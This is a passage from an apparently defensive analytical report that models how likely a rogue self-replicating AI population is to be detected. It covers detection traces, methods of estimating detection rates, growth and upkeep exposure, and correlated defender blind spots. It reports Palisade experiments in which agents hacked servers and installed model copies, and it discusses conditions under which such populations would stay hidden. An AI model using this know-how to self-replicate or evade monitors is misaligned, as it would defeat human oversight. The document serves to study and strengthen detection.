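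| Traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers | Purchase | Medium | High |
| Habits common to agents' infrastructure, such as a default cloud provider | Purchase, account | Medium | Medium |
| Far more thorough work than the task requires | Intrusion, human contact | High | High |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Account, intrusion | Medium | Low |

A system copying itself across infrastructure is the trace that best fits a rogue AI population, and the only one of the twelve with a low grade for feasibility. The grade would be high if regulators gave investigators access to private records. Hosting firms are therefore much better placed than outsiders to notice a population spreading. Bollinger and colleagues describe open-source methods as a complement to other sources, and say that these methods alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or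 with high confidence.

Their interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models for customers, because an agent has to send each step of its thinking to one of a small number of cloud providers. This works for an agent that rents access to a model, but the case is weaker for a population that has its own copies of the weights. Such a population would still need machines to run on, but it wouldn't need to send its reasoning to a model provider. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

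These grades are judgements, and an analyst can't turn them into rates. High feasibility means that collecting the trace is practical, but it doesn't measure how many interactions leave that trace or how often someone looking would spot it. The paper describes its frameworks as exploratory and not validated against real incidents, because none have been confirmed. The grades are still a good guide to which chances to include in the calculation and which organisations to ask for data.

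### Estimating p when the misses are invisible

Researchers in other fields have long had to count things that people hide, and four of their methods could help here. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

The most direct method is a planted trial, in which defenders stage the interactions themselves and count how many their colleagues notice. A hosting firm might have a small team place 500 test orders that resemble those of an AI agent, without telling the staff who review orders. If the reviewers flag six, the estimated chance of noticing such an order is 6/500, or 1.2%. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%.

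Picus's simulations are very large planted trials and, like all such trials, they test only what the designers thought to imitate. They also tend to stop too early to estimate recognition. The firm would have to follow the six flagged orders to learn what the reviewers concluded, and the reviewers would quite possibly attribute all six to ordinary card fraud.

That would leave no recognitions in 500 trials, but p could still be above zero. If p were 1%, a result like this would be very unlikely (0.99^500 is less than 1%), so p is probably smaller. The rule of three gives a more precise limit. By the baseline formula, the chance of seeing nothing in n trials falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials with no detections an analyst can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 trials.

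The figure of 0.6% per purchase is a ceiling on p, not an estimate of it. If p were that high, the five purchases that set up each copy in the running example would add 0.03 expected detections, and the population would reach an even chance of recognition after only 23 copies. But the trials are just as consistent with a p of one in a million. To show that p is no higher than the example's 0.0001, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a recognition.

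The rule also requires a known number of trials. We can't use it to derive an upper limit on p from the absence of any confirmed rogue AI population, because nobody knows how many interactions such populations have had, and the number may be zero.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate a total, including whatever neither list caught. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose a hosting firm has identified 200 accounts belonging to a rogue population and a payment company has identified 150, with 30 on both lists. The hosting firm found 30 of the payment company's 150, or 20%. If it also found 20% of the accounts the payment company missed, its 200 accounts are 20% of the total, which would be about 1,000.

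Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 accounts. The two companies know of 320 between them, so they have missed about 680. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 30, and the true total could easily be 700 or 1,300. Still, the hosting firm can now estimate its chance of identifying an account at about 20%, allowing for the ones it missed.

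The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an account's chance of being on the other, which is often false. Both companies will tend to find the clumsiest accounts, and one may have tipped off the other. Either makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total comes out too low and p too high. If the companies serve different customers, the overlap is too small, so the total comes out too high and p too low. The estimate also excludes any account that neither company could have seen because it used another host and another payment method.

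Criminologists can also survey people anonymously about how often they have committed an offence, then compare the answers with arrests. Suppose 10,000 adults admit to a total of 400 fraudulent online purchases in the past year. In a country of 50 million adults, that scales up to two million offences. If the police made 6,000 arrests for that offence in the same year, the chance of arrest per offence was 0.3%.

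People under-report their offences even in anonymous surveys, and the busiest offenders may not answer at all. Both problems make the count of offences too low and p too high. An arrest also comes much later than the moment someone notices an offence, if it comes at all. A bank may refuse a payment or refund the customer and never call the police. Any figure for an AI population could only be borrowed from human offenders, who get tired, talk to friends and fear prison.

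### Ranges for each kind of interaction

The ranges below bring these figures together. None of them comes from measurements of AI agents. "Borrowed" marks figures taken from data on human offenders or on imitations of their attacks. The ranges for recognition are illustrative guesses that run from a tenth of the running example's figure to ten times that figure.

| Kind | Chance that somebody notices | Basis | Chance of recognition | Basis |
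|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 0.1% to 10% | Guess | 0.00001 to 0.001 | Guess |
| Account creation | 10% to 90% | Upper end borrowed, from Facebook's figures; lower end a guess | 0.000005 to 0.0005 | Guess |
| Intrusion | 14% to 78% | Lower end borrowed, from Picus's alert rate; upper end a guess, for ten independent steps | 0.00003 to 0.003 | Guess |
| Human contact | 0.01% to 1% | Guess, with North Korean workers in mind | 0.000005 to 0.0005 | Guess |

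If every figure for recognition is at the bottom of its range, each new copy in the running example adds 0.0002 expected detections, and the chance of recognition reaches 50% at about 3,500 copies. If every figure is at the top, it reaches 50% at about 35 copies. More precise figures for noticing would hardly narrow that gap. Even if the alert rate for intrusions were known to be exactly 14%, the chance of recognition would span almost its whole range, depending on whether one alert in 50 or one in 5,000 led somebody to the right conclusion. Planted trials could narrow the gap if the testers also recorded what the staff thought they had found.

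## How exposure grows with the size of the population

In the running example, the chance of recognition reaches 50% at about 350 copies, counting only the interactions needed to set each copy up. Running copies also have to pay for servers, log in to accounts and answer messages, and each of these is another interaction. The risk from this upkeep depends on how many copies have been running and for how long, so the analyst needs a model of how the population grows.

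### Exposure per added copy

Suppose that a population starts with N₀ copies and grows by the same percentage every day. After t days it has

N(t) = N₀e^(gt)

copies, where g is the daily growth rate. It equals 0.69 divided by the doubling time in days, so a population that doubles every 30 days has a g of about 0.023.

Acquiring each added copy involves purchases, accounts and other interactions that occur only once. If each acquisition leads to *a* expected detections, growth from N₀ to N copies contributes *a*(N − N₀) to H, the expected number of detections so far.

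Upkeep continues for as long as a copy runs. If a copy has m upkeep interactions a day, each with probability p of leading to detection, then one copy running for one day (a copy-day) adds mp expected detections. Adding up the copies over the whole period gives the number of copy-days:

∫₀ᵗ N₀e^(gs) ds = (N − N₀)/g

Upkeep has therefore contributed mp(N − N₀)/g. Adding the two contributions gives

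H = κ(N − N₀), where κ = a + mp/g

Kappa (κ) is the exposure per added copy. It contains no t, so how long the population has been running matters only through g.

An exponentially growing population always consists mostly of young copies, so the upkeep per copy added stays constant as the population grows, even though upkeep builds up with time. If the population doubles every 30 days, half its copies are less than 30 days old, whether there are 100 of them or 10,000. Over its whole history, it accumulates 1/g, or 43 copy-days, for each copy added, where g is the growth rate.

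For the same reason, many of the infections in an epidemic are recent. Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* that in an uncontrolled COVID-19 outbreak where each case infects 2.9 others, 30% of all infections so far would have happened in the last two days.

A rogue population that doubles every 30 days takes about nine months to reach 500 copies if it starts with one copy, and a little over three months if it starts with 50. The expected number of detections by then differs by only about 10% between the two cases, because both populations have added nearly the same number of copies.

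### The running example with upkeep

In the illustrative example, one acquisition adds 0.002 expected detections. Suppose each copy also has 10 upkeep interactions a day, each with a 0.00001 chance of leading to recognition. The population starts with 10 copies and doubles every 30 days. Upkeep then adds 10 × 0.00001/0.0231, or about 0.0043, expected detections for each added copy. The total κ is about 0.0063, and upkeep accounts for about two-thirds of it.

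The survival probability is e^(−H), as in the baseline. The first detection comes after an average of 1/κ, or about 158, added copies. The median is 0.69/κ, or about 110, so half of all such populations would be detected before adding that many copies. Including upkeep cuts the median to less than a third of the 350 copies for acquisitions alone, even though each upkeep interaction is a fifth as risky as opening an account.

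With the numbers used here, each doubling is more likely than the last to expose the population, because it adds twice as many copies. A population that is still undetected has a 6% chance of being detected as it grows from 10 copies to 20, a 22% chance as it grows from 40 to 80, and a 64% chance as it grows from 160 to 320.

The estimates of p would have to be far too high for a large population to be likely to stay hidden. In the example, the expected number of detections reaches about 63 by the time the population grows to 10,000 copies. For an even chance of reaching that size undetected, it would have to be 0.69, so every p would have to be about 91 times lower. The chance of recognition per purchase, for instance, would have to be about one in 900,000 instead of one in 10,000.

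If every p, including the one for upkeep, were a tenth of the example's figure, the chance of reaching 10,000 copies unseen would still be only 0.2%. That tenfold reduction corresponds to the bottom of the range suggested earlier for recognition, but p could be lower still, so exposure might be too rare to matter at this size. It can't be too rare to matter at every size, though, because reaching 100,000 copies unseen would need a p about ten times lower again.

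### Why growing slowly seldom hides a population

If p is constant, slower growth makes a population more likely to be detected by the time it reaches a given size. Each copy runs for longer before the population reaches that size, so each added copy comes with more upkeep. The figures below use the illustrative probabilities and a starting population of 10 copies.

| Doubling time | κ | Average copies added by first detection | Median copies added | Day on which the chance reaches 50% |
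|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.0030 | 332 | 230 | 32 |
| 15 days | 0.0042 | 240 | 166 | 62 |
| 30 days | 0.0063 | 158 | 110 | 107 |
| 60 days | 0.0107 | 94 | 65 | 174 |
| 120 days | 0.0193 | 52 | 36 | 264 |

A slow-growing population lasts longer before somebody finds it, but it is much smaller by then. The population that doubles every 15 days typically reaches a larger size before detection and reaches it sooner, and both are worse for defenders.

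Slower growth reduces a population's exposure only if it lowers p enough to offset the added upkeep. In the example, going from a 30-day to a 60-day doubling time raises the upkeep part of κ from 0.0043 to 0.0087. That is more than the entire old κ, so the population would be more exposed even if slower growth made acquisitions completely undetectable. Every p would have to fall by about 41% to keep κ unchanged.

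p might fall that much if most detections came from checks that react to speed, as Facebook's do when a spammer opens accounts in bulk. Hosting firms probably also look harder at new customers when many sign up at once. Such a fall is much less likely where checks happen at a steady rate. A billing department that reviews every account once a month checks a slow-growing population's accounts as often as a fast-growing one's, and slower growth gives it more months to question them.

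An analyst can find out which situation applies by asking defenders what triggered their past detections. If sudden bursts triggered nearly all of them, defenders may be missing populations that grow slowly. Regular checks on existing customers would help to catch these, because the copies that have been running longest would be checked the most times.

### Why single outcomes scatter

In the illustrative example, a population adds an average of 158 copies before it is caught, but any one population could end up far from that average. A single event ends each population's growth, so luck doesn't average out over many events. One population in ten would be caught before adding 17 copies, while another one in ten would add more than 360. The middle 90% of outcomes run from about 8 copies to about 470.

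Epidemiologists have studied the same problem because they want to know how far a disease has spread by the time a doctor finds the first case. Trapman and Bootsma (2008), in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*, proved that the number of people infectious at that moment follows a geometric distribution, whose fixed chance is here called q. In the baseline, the number of interactions up to the first detection also follows a geometric distribution, with p as the fixed chance at each step.

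The reason is easiest to see if nobody recovers. Suppose each case infects others at a rate λ and comes to a doctor's attention at a rate δ. With k cases, new infections happen at a rate λk and detections at a rate δk. Both rates are proportional to k, so each event until the first detection has the same probability, δ/(λ + δ), of being that detection, however many cases there are.

When people do recover, the probability becomes

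q = δ/(δ + (1 − π)λ)

where π is the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out before anyone detects it. Trapman and Bootsma's result holds for infectious periods of any distribution, but it has other conditions. The outbreak starts with one case. Each case infects others and risks detection at constant rates throughout its infectious period. The susceptible population is so large that the disease has not begun to run out of people. And the result covers only outbreaks that somebody detects before they die out.

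A rogue AI population meets some of these conditions better than others. Its copies have many interactions when they start and fewer later, so their risk of detection isn't constant over time. The geometric distribution still holds if no copy ever stops, because each added copy carries the same chance of detection, about 0.63% in the example, however many others are running. It also holds if the population starts with ten copies instead of one. If copies fail or shut down, the distribution is only an approximation.

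A copy may also have to earn money for weeks before it can pay for another, much as an infected person may not be infectious right away. Trapman and Bootsma report that, in simulations, the geometric result can fail when there is such a delay and infectious periods aren't exponentially distributed.

This result also limits what defenders could learn from populations they had caught. The sizes at first detection follow a geometric distribution, whose only parameter is q, so a list of sizes can only be used to estimate q. A fast-growing population that is easy to spot can produce the same sizes as a slow-growing one that is hard to spot. To tell them apart, an investigator would also need dates, such as the day the first copy started, which hosting firms might have in their payment records.

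The Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus is a real example of this calculation. The first British sample dates from 20 September 2020. Czuppon and colleagues assumed that health services detected about 25% of infections and that laboratories sequenced about 4.2% of samples, so each infection would have about a 1% chance of revealing the variant. At that rate, the first infection to be sequenced would be the 95th on average, with a median of 66. The team estimated that the variant had first appeared in early August.

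They also found that outbreaks which survive tend to grow unusually fast at the start, because those that start slowly are more likely to die out. The same would apply to rogue populations whose copies often fail. Anyone who measured g from the first weeks of a surviving population would probably overestimate its later growth, and so underestimate κ.

### Palisade's replication experiments

The most direct evidence on how fast a rogue population could grow comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In more than 1,000 experiments, the team gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that runs it. The agent had no human help, and a run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

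Each target was a web application that the researchers had built with a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit. The open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay with their developers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The results below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

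| Model | Runs | Working copies | Runs per working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | none succeeded |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | none succeeded |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 (33%) | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 (19%) | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | none succeeded |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 (13%) | 7.8 |
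| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) | 3 |

Claude's score for breaking in and installing software rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but that doesn't mean Claude could copy itself. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so only 15% of all its runs produced a working copy.

The failures help in estimating κ. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 30 of its 47 runs but produced only nine working copies, so most of its successful break-ins left traces without enlarging the population. Counting one intrusion per copy would miss these. The acquisition part of κ should include every attempt, which for a weak model could mean several intrusions per new copy.

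Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make the next one. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one server to the next three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no human involved after the first instruction. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, where each server had a different weakness, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

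### What very fast growth would do

Palisade built a public simulator that chains these results together, using the measured success rates and copying times. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Claude Opus reaches 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulator. The researchers stress that this is an upper limit, not a realistic baseline, because the simulator supplies unlimited targets.

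Growth from one copy to 13,000 in twelve hours means the population doubles every 53 minutes. That gives a g of about 19 a day, roughly 800 times the figure in the running example. Upkeep would then hardly matter, because the copies would be too new to have needed any. But κ can't fall below the 0.002 that comes from acquisitions, so the average number of copies added before the first detection would rise only from 158 to about 500. In theory, 13,000 copies would bring about 26 expected detections.

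Those detections might come too late. The formula for H assumes that any detection happens at the moment of the interaction, but a fraud team may take days to look at a payment. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, a study of how to sample for spreading infections, includes this delay. In its model, the expected level of infection at first detection is proportional to the growth rate divided by the rate of effective sampling, which matches 1/κ when upkeep is the only risk. A delay in detection multiplies that level by e^(g × delay).

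With a 30-day doubling time, a 30-day delay doubles the size of the population at first detection, from about 170 running copies to 340 in the example. With a 15-day doubling time, the same delay quadruples it, from about 250 to 1,000. At the simulator's speed, a one-day delay would multiply it by more than a hundred million, though the population would run out of machines before reaching that size. Fast growth is dangerous mainly because the population can grow so much before the people looking for it find it, and much less because it lowers κ.

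Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which they say is faster than people can investigate and respond to incidents. Defenders could notice large file transfers, unusual processor use, new model-serving software and network scanning, but all except the scanning are routine wherever people work with AI.

Outside experts doubt that such growth would go unnoticed for long. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new host would be extremely easy to notice. The Qwen model that Claude installed takes up about 119 gigabytes, so making 13,000 copies in half a day would require moving about 1.5 petabytes.

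If O'Reilly is right, the acquisition part of κ, which speed can't reduce, would be far higher for a population that spread this way than in the running example. His objection is weaker for smaller models, which need less data, and for networks that nobody monitors.

### Limits on growth

The simulator also leaves out the supply of suitable machines. The model Claude installed in the tests ran on two H100 processors, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 processors, all in servers that the agents could reach and break into. Air and colleagues gave the agents the name of each target, and they think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck in practice. Real servers also tend to have layers of defence that the targets lacked. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, agrees with Thickstun that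 the most powerful models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, need too many resources to spread at present.

In an experiment with a limited supply of machines, an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spread at a roughly linear rate at first, then slowed as only the harder targets remained. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 computers, in which the worm reached 20.4 machines on average.

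The conditions still favored the worm, because every computer had at least one weakness and the network had no antivirus software or active firewall. The worm needed 954 attempts to make 306 copies, or about three attempts per copy. The network of 33 machines was too small to show whether growth would have been exponential with more targets, and the copies shared a fixed pool of processors. But the result is a reason not to assume that self-replicating copies will multiply exponentially for long.

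If growth isn't exponential, κ isn't constant, and exposure again depends on time. Suppose the illustrative population starts with 10 copies and adds two a day. After 50 days it has added 100 copies and accumulated 0.5 expected detections. After 100 days it has added 200 copies and accumulated 1.5. Exposure tripled while the number of added copies only doubled, because the copies are older on average and each has had more upkeep.

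A population that stops growing still risks detection because its existing copies need upkeep. A hundred copies with the example's upkeep together add 0.01 expected detections per day, which gives a 50% chance of detection within about 70 days.

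## When the chances are not independent

The calculations so far treat interactions as independent, but they can share a common cause, a fact that changes many detection chances at once. For example, if no one at any hosting firm has ever considered that a customer might be an AI with no operator, no one will recognise the population's first purchase or any of the next thousand. Common causes usually make a large population more likely to still be hidden than in the baseline.

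### One coin or a thousand

If p varies independently from one interaction to the next, the baseline calculation still works with the average p. For example, if a separate coin toss decides whether each seller is careful (p = 0.002) or careless (p = 0), the average p is 0.001. The population then escapes detection through 1,000 purchases with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, as in the baseline.

If all the sellers used the same fraud-checking service, a single coin toss might decide whether they are all careless. Half the time every seller is careless and the population is certain to survive. The other half of the time it survives with probability 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. The overall chance of survival is the average of the two, 57%. The average p and the expected number of detections haven't changed, but all the detections now fall in the half of cases where the sellers are careful.

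### Why the error always goes the same way

A shared unknown can only raise the survival probability above the baseline if the average p stays the same. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Let h be the expected number of detections once the shared fact is known, and let H be the average of h over everything the fact might be. The survival probability for a given h is e^(−h).

1. Plot e^(−h) against h and draw the straight line that touches the curve at h = H. The curve bends upwards, so it never drops below that line: e^(−h) ≥ e^(−H) − e^(−H)(h − H).
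2. Average both sides over the possible values of h. The average of h − H is zero, so the last term disappears.
3. The average of e^(−h) is therefore at least e^(−H).

The true survival probability is the average of e^(−h), whereas the baseline uses e^(−H). The two are equal only if h is certain. If h is equally likely to be 1 or 19, for example, H is 10 and the baseline gives 0.005%, but the true probability is about 18%. Nearly all of that comes from the half of cases in which h is 1.

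*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on what defenders gain by repeating a check, derives the same inequality for (1 − p)^n. It warns that replacing a varying success rate with its average is optimistic.

Assuming independence causes little error when H is small. When H is 0.1, even a very uncertain shared rate lowers the chance of detection only from 9.5% to about 9%. The error starts to matter as H approaches one, and it becomes enormous for large populations, which are almost certain to be caught under the baseline.

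### Putting a number on the shared uncertainty

Survival statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because people differ in unseen ways, called frailty, that affect their risk of dying at every age. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* explains that in a frailty model, each person's risk is a common baseline multiplied by that person's frailty, z. For a rogue AI population, a single z can multiply the detection chance of every interaction. An analyst who does not know whether the estimates of p are all too high or all too low is uncertain about z.

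The usual choice for z is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. If the average of z is fixed at 1, a single number k sets the spread: the variance is 1/k, so a small k means a lot of uncertainty. Averaging e^(−zH) over this distribution gives a survival probability of

(1 + H/k)^(−k)

*A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates*, a paper on medical survival data, uses the same formula and acknowledges that much of the gamma distribution's appeal is mathematical convenience. Nobody has shown that uncertainty about detecting AI agents follows a gamma distribution.

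In the illustrative running example, κ is about 0.0063, so the population reaches H = 10 after adding about 1,580 copies. The table shows how shared uncertainty changes the survival probability at that point and the number of copies the population adds before the chance of recognition reaches 50% and 95%. The last row covers an all-or-nothing case, with a 30% chance that defenders can't recognise this kind of activity at all. Every row has the same average rate.

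| Assumption about the shared rate | Middle 90% of z | Survival at H = 10 | Copies added at 50% | Copies added at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly (the baseline) | 1 | 0.005% | 110 | 470 |
| Gamma, k = 5 | 0.39 to 1.8 | 0.4% | 117 | 650 |
| Gamma, k = 2 | 0.18 to 2.4 | 2.8% | 131 | 1,100 |
| Gamma, k = 1 | 0.05 to 3.0 | 9% | 158 | 3,000 |
| Gamma, k = 0.5 | 0.004 to 3.8 | 22% | 237 | 31,500 |
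| 30% chance of blind defenders | 0 or 1.4 | 30% | 138 | never |

The 50% column barely changes, while the 95% column goes from 470 copies to 31,500 and then to "never". Leaving out dependence therefore has little effect on an estimate of the median, but any claim that a population of some size would "almost certainly" have been caught has to account for it. With k = 1 or below, even the average number of copies added before detection is infinite, because a few very well-hidden populations dominate the average.

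The earlier guesses for recognition span a hundredfold range. If an analyst is that unsure, and expects to be wrong in the same direction for purchases, accounts, intrusions and human contacts, a reasonable k is between 0.5 and 1. Survival at H = 10 is then between 9% and 22%, thousands of times the baseline figure.

This weakens the earlier conclusion that 10,000 copies, with 63 expected detections, could hardly stay hidden. Their chance of staying hidden is about 2% with k = 1, 9% with k = 0.5 and 30% if the defenders may be blind. Growth to that size would still probably expose a population, but detection is no longer nearly certain, as it was in the baseline.

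### Survivors are a selected group

Under the baseline, a population that has stayed undetected faces the same risk from its next hundred copies as from its first hundred. With a shared unknown, the estimated risk from the next hundred is lower, because defenders catch the conspicuous populations early and the ones still running are mostly hard to see. *Survival Models on Unobserved Heterogeneity and their Applications* describes the equivalent effect in human mortality, where frailer people tend to die sooner and so change the pattern of deaths among those who remain.

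If k = 1 and a population is still undetected at H = 10, its average z is 1/11. Its chance of being detected over its next 158 copies is about 8%, compared with 63% under the baseline. An observer who compared many such populations would see the detection rate fall with size and might conclude that the copies had become stealthier, even though no copy had changed.

### The floor that blind defenders leave

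If there is a 30% chance that defenders are blind to a population's activity, the survival probability can approach 30% but never go below it, however many interactions occur, because in the blind case none of them can lead to detection. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the general rule that, with enough repetition, the chance of success approaches one minus the probability that the shared rate is exactly zero. Cure models in medical statistics similarly assume that some patients will never relapse, however long the study follows them.

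The 30% is illustrative, and an analyst should be reluctant to use a figure that high without a reason. Blindness produces a floor only if it covers every kind of interaction. When a single monitor is not running, as happened at OpenAI in 2026, one observer is lost and the rest can still detect the AI. If nobody anywhere could recognise a rogue AI from an intrusion, κ in the running example would fall only from 0.0063 to 0.0060, because purchases, accounts, human contacts and upkeep would still give people chances to recognise it.

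It is more plausible that everyone would fail to recognize a rogue AI than that everyone would fail to notice anything suspicious. Thousands of firms have their own fraud checks, and it would be odd if none of them flagged anything. But to recognize that a rogue AI is behind a flagged payment, a reviewer has to think of that possibility, and the reviewers may all fail to do so. The news coverage of 2026 has presumably made such a shared failure less likely.

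Records can't establish whether a rate is zero or just tiny. Suppose p in the blind case were one in a million rather than zero. A bound proved in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that this would change the probability of any given pattern of detections after 10,000 interactions by at most 0.3 percentage points (0.3 × 10,000 × 0.000001). The two cases are much the same for a population of practical size, so it is enough to ask how likely p is to be negligible.

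A floor also lasts only as long as the blind spot does. If there were a 5% chance each month that somebody fixed the blind spot, it would remain in about 21% of cases after roughly seven months, the time the example population takes to add 1,580 copies, and in about 1% after five years. Slow growth is therefore riskier for a hidden population than a permanent floor would suggest.

### Where common causes come from

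Copies of one model share their weights, so they tend to share their mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with AI agents that answered forecasting questions. For pairs of agents running the same model, the correlation between errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. It ranged from 0.59 for Meta's Llama to 0.83 for a model from Mistral. Ten agents trading in a market got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly fewer than one agent working alone.

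Forecasting is very different from renting servers, so the size of the correlation may not be the same, but the pattern probably is. If a platform notices something odd in how one copy fills in a sign-up form, the same oddity will probably expose the other copies. If nobody notices it, the population can open thousands of accounts.

Defenders also share suppliers. Hosting firms use the same few payment companies, and many organisations buy the same detection product, so a gap in that product affects all of them. Nuclear engineers look for such links by grouping components that are alike in features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and they treat each group as likely to fail together, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst could group defenders by detection supplier, payment company and training in the same way.

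Buying security products from different suppliers may help less than it appears to, especially if the products rely on AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that also applies to security work, better screening models will catch more, but the threats they miss will increasingly be the same ones.

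Even completely separate detectors may not fail independently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs that people had written separately to one specification failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for everyone. A rogue copy that rents an ordinary server at an ordinary price may likewise be hard for every detector to notice.

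### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple way to account for shared failures. They split the failure rate of each component in a backup group into failures that affect only that component and failures that take out the whole group. The beta factor is the share of the total rate that comes from whole-group failures. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces it to the engineer Fleming and notes that it remains the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508.

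Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and their formula also works for observers of a rogue population. Let γ be the chance that a shared cause makes all the observers miss it, and let q be each observer's own chance of missing it otherwise. With j observers, the chance that all of them miss it is

γ + (1 − γ)q^j

If ten organisations each have a 50% chance of missing a population and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or 0.1%. If a fifth of each one's misses come from a shared cause, γ is 0.1 and the chance that all ten miss it is 10%, a hundred times higher. With a hundred such organisations, the chance is still 10%. Adding one organisation that doesn't share the cause cuts it to 5%, even if that organisation also has a 50% chance of missing the population.

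This is a good argument for looking at how defenders differ as well as how often they detect something. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that AI safety research should often favour a technique that fails in different ways from the others over one that fails less often but at the same time as they do.

The beta factor comes from equipment that fails on particular occasions, but some shared failures last across many interactions. If the ten organisations' shared failure arose afresh with each interaction, the population would escape detection in one interaction with probability 10%, in two with probability 1% and in three with probability 0.1%. If the shared failure is a lasting ignorance of what rogue AI looks like, the chance of escape stays at 10% however many interactions follow. An analyst therefore has to ask how long each common cause lasts, counting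 a server outage in the p of the interactions it affects and a gap in everyone's training in z.

Nuclear records suggest that the beta factor can be small. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a closely related figure in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. When motor-driven pumps in a pair fail to start, about 1.1% of failure events disable both pumps, or 3.5% if the cause is environmental. Engineers who lack data can estimate the beta factor with a checklist. In the version described in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), the highest score in every category gives 30%.

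Those figures would probably be far too low for a rogue AI population, because copies of a model are the same software, while two pumps share only a manufacturer and a maintenance crew. Ghanem and Al-Bander make this point about AI auditors, which share components by construction.

Even nuclear engineers struggle to estimate how often components fail together from a shared cause. The NRC's database holds 164 of these common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become harder as the events become rarer. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often it fails with others. Similarly, fraud teams can say how many orders they flag, but few could say how often their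 misses coincide with another firm's.

### A tempting formula that gives the wrong answer

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* also reports that ten copies of a model are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. That comes from the formula for effective sample size. For n observations with a correlation of ρ between each pair, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This smaller number describes how precisely n related observations measure a rate, because the formula behind it corrects the variance of an average. Substituting it for n in 1 − (1 − p)^n does not correctly account for the dependence, because correlations between pairs of interactions don't determine the chance that every interaction passes undetected.

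*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* compares two cases in which the average p is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.1. In one, p is 0.19 with probability 10/19 and otherwise zero, so the cumulative chance of detection levels off at 53%. In the other, p varies smoothly and is never zero, so the cumulative chance climbs towards 100%. The effective sample size is the same in both cases and approaches ten as n grows. Putting ten into the baseline formula gives 65%, which is wrong for both.

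Because the probabilities in this field are so small, an analyst can learn almost nothing about the long-run chance of detection from the correlation. With an average p of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.01, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. The effective sample size can also change with the cutoff being studied, even when the records stay the same. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that in one collection of about 1,000 rows of text, it rose from 217 to 621 as the cutoff moved from the middle of the data to the top 5%.

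An analyst can allow for dependence by listing the possible shared facts, giving each a probability, working out the chance of survival under each, and taking the weighted average. The gamma formula is a shortcut for this calculation when the possibilities form a continuous range.

### Weak signals that add up

Dependence can also work against a hidden population, because observers remember what they have seen. Several oddities that nobody would investigate separately may be alarming together. Everything above leaves this out, since it assumes that an interaction either leads to detection or leaves the population's position unchanged.

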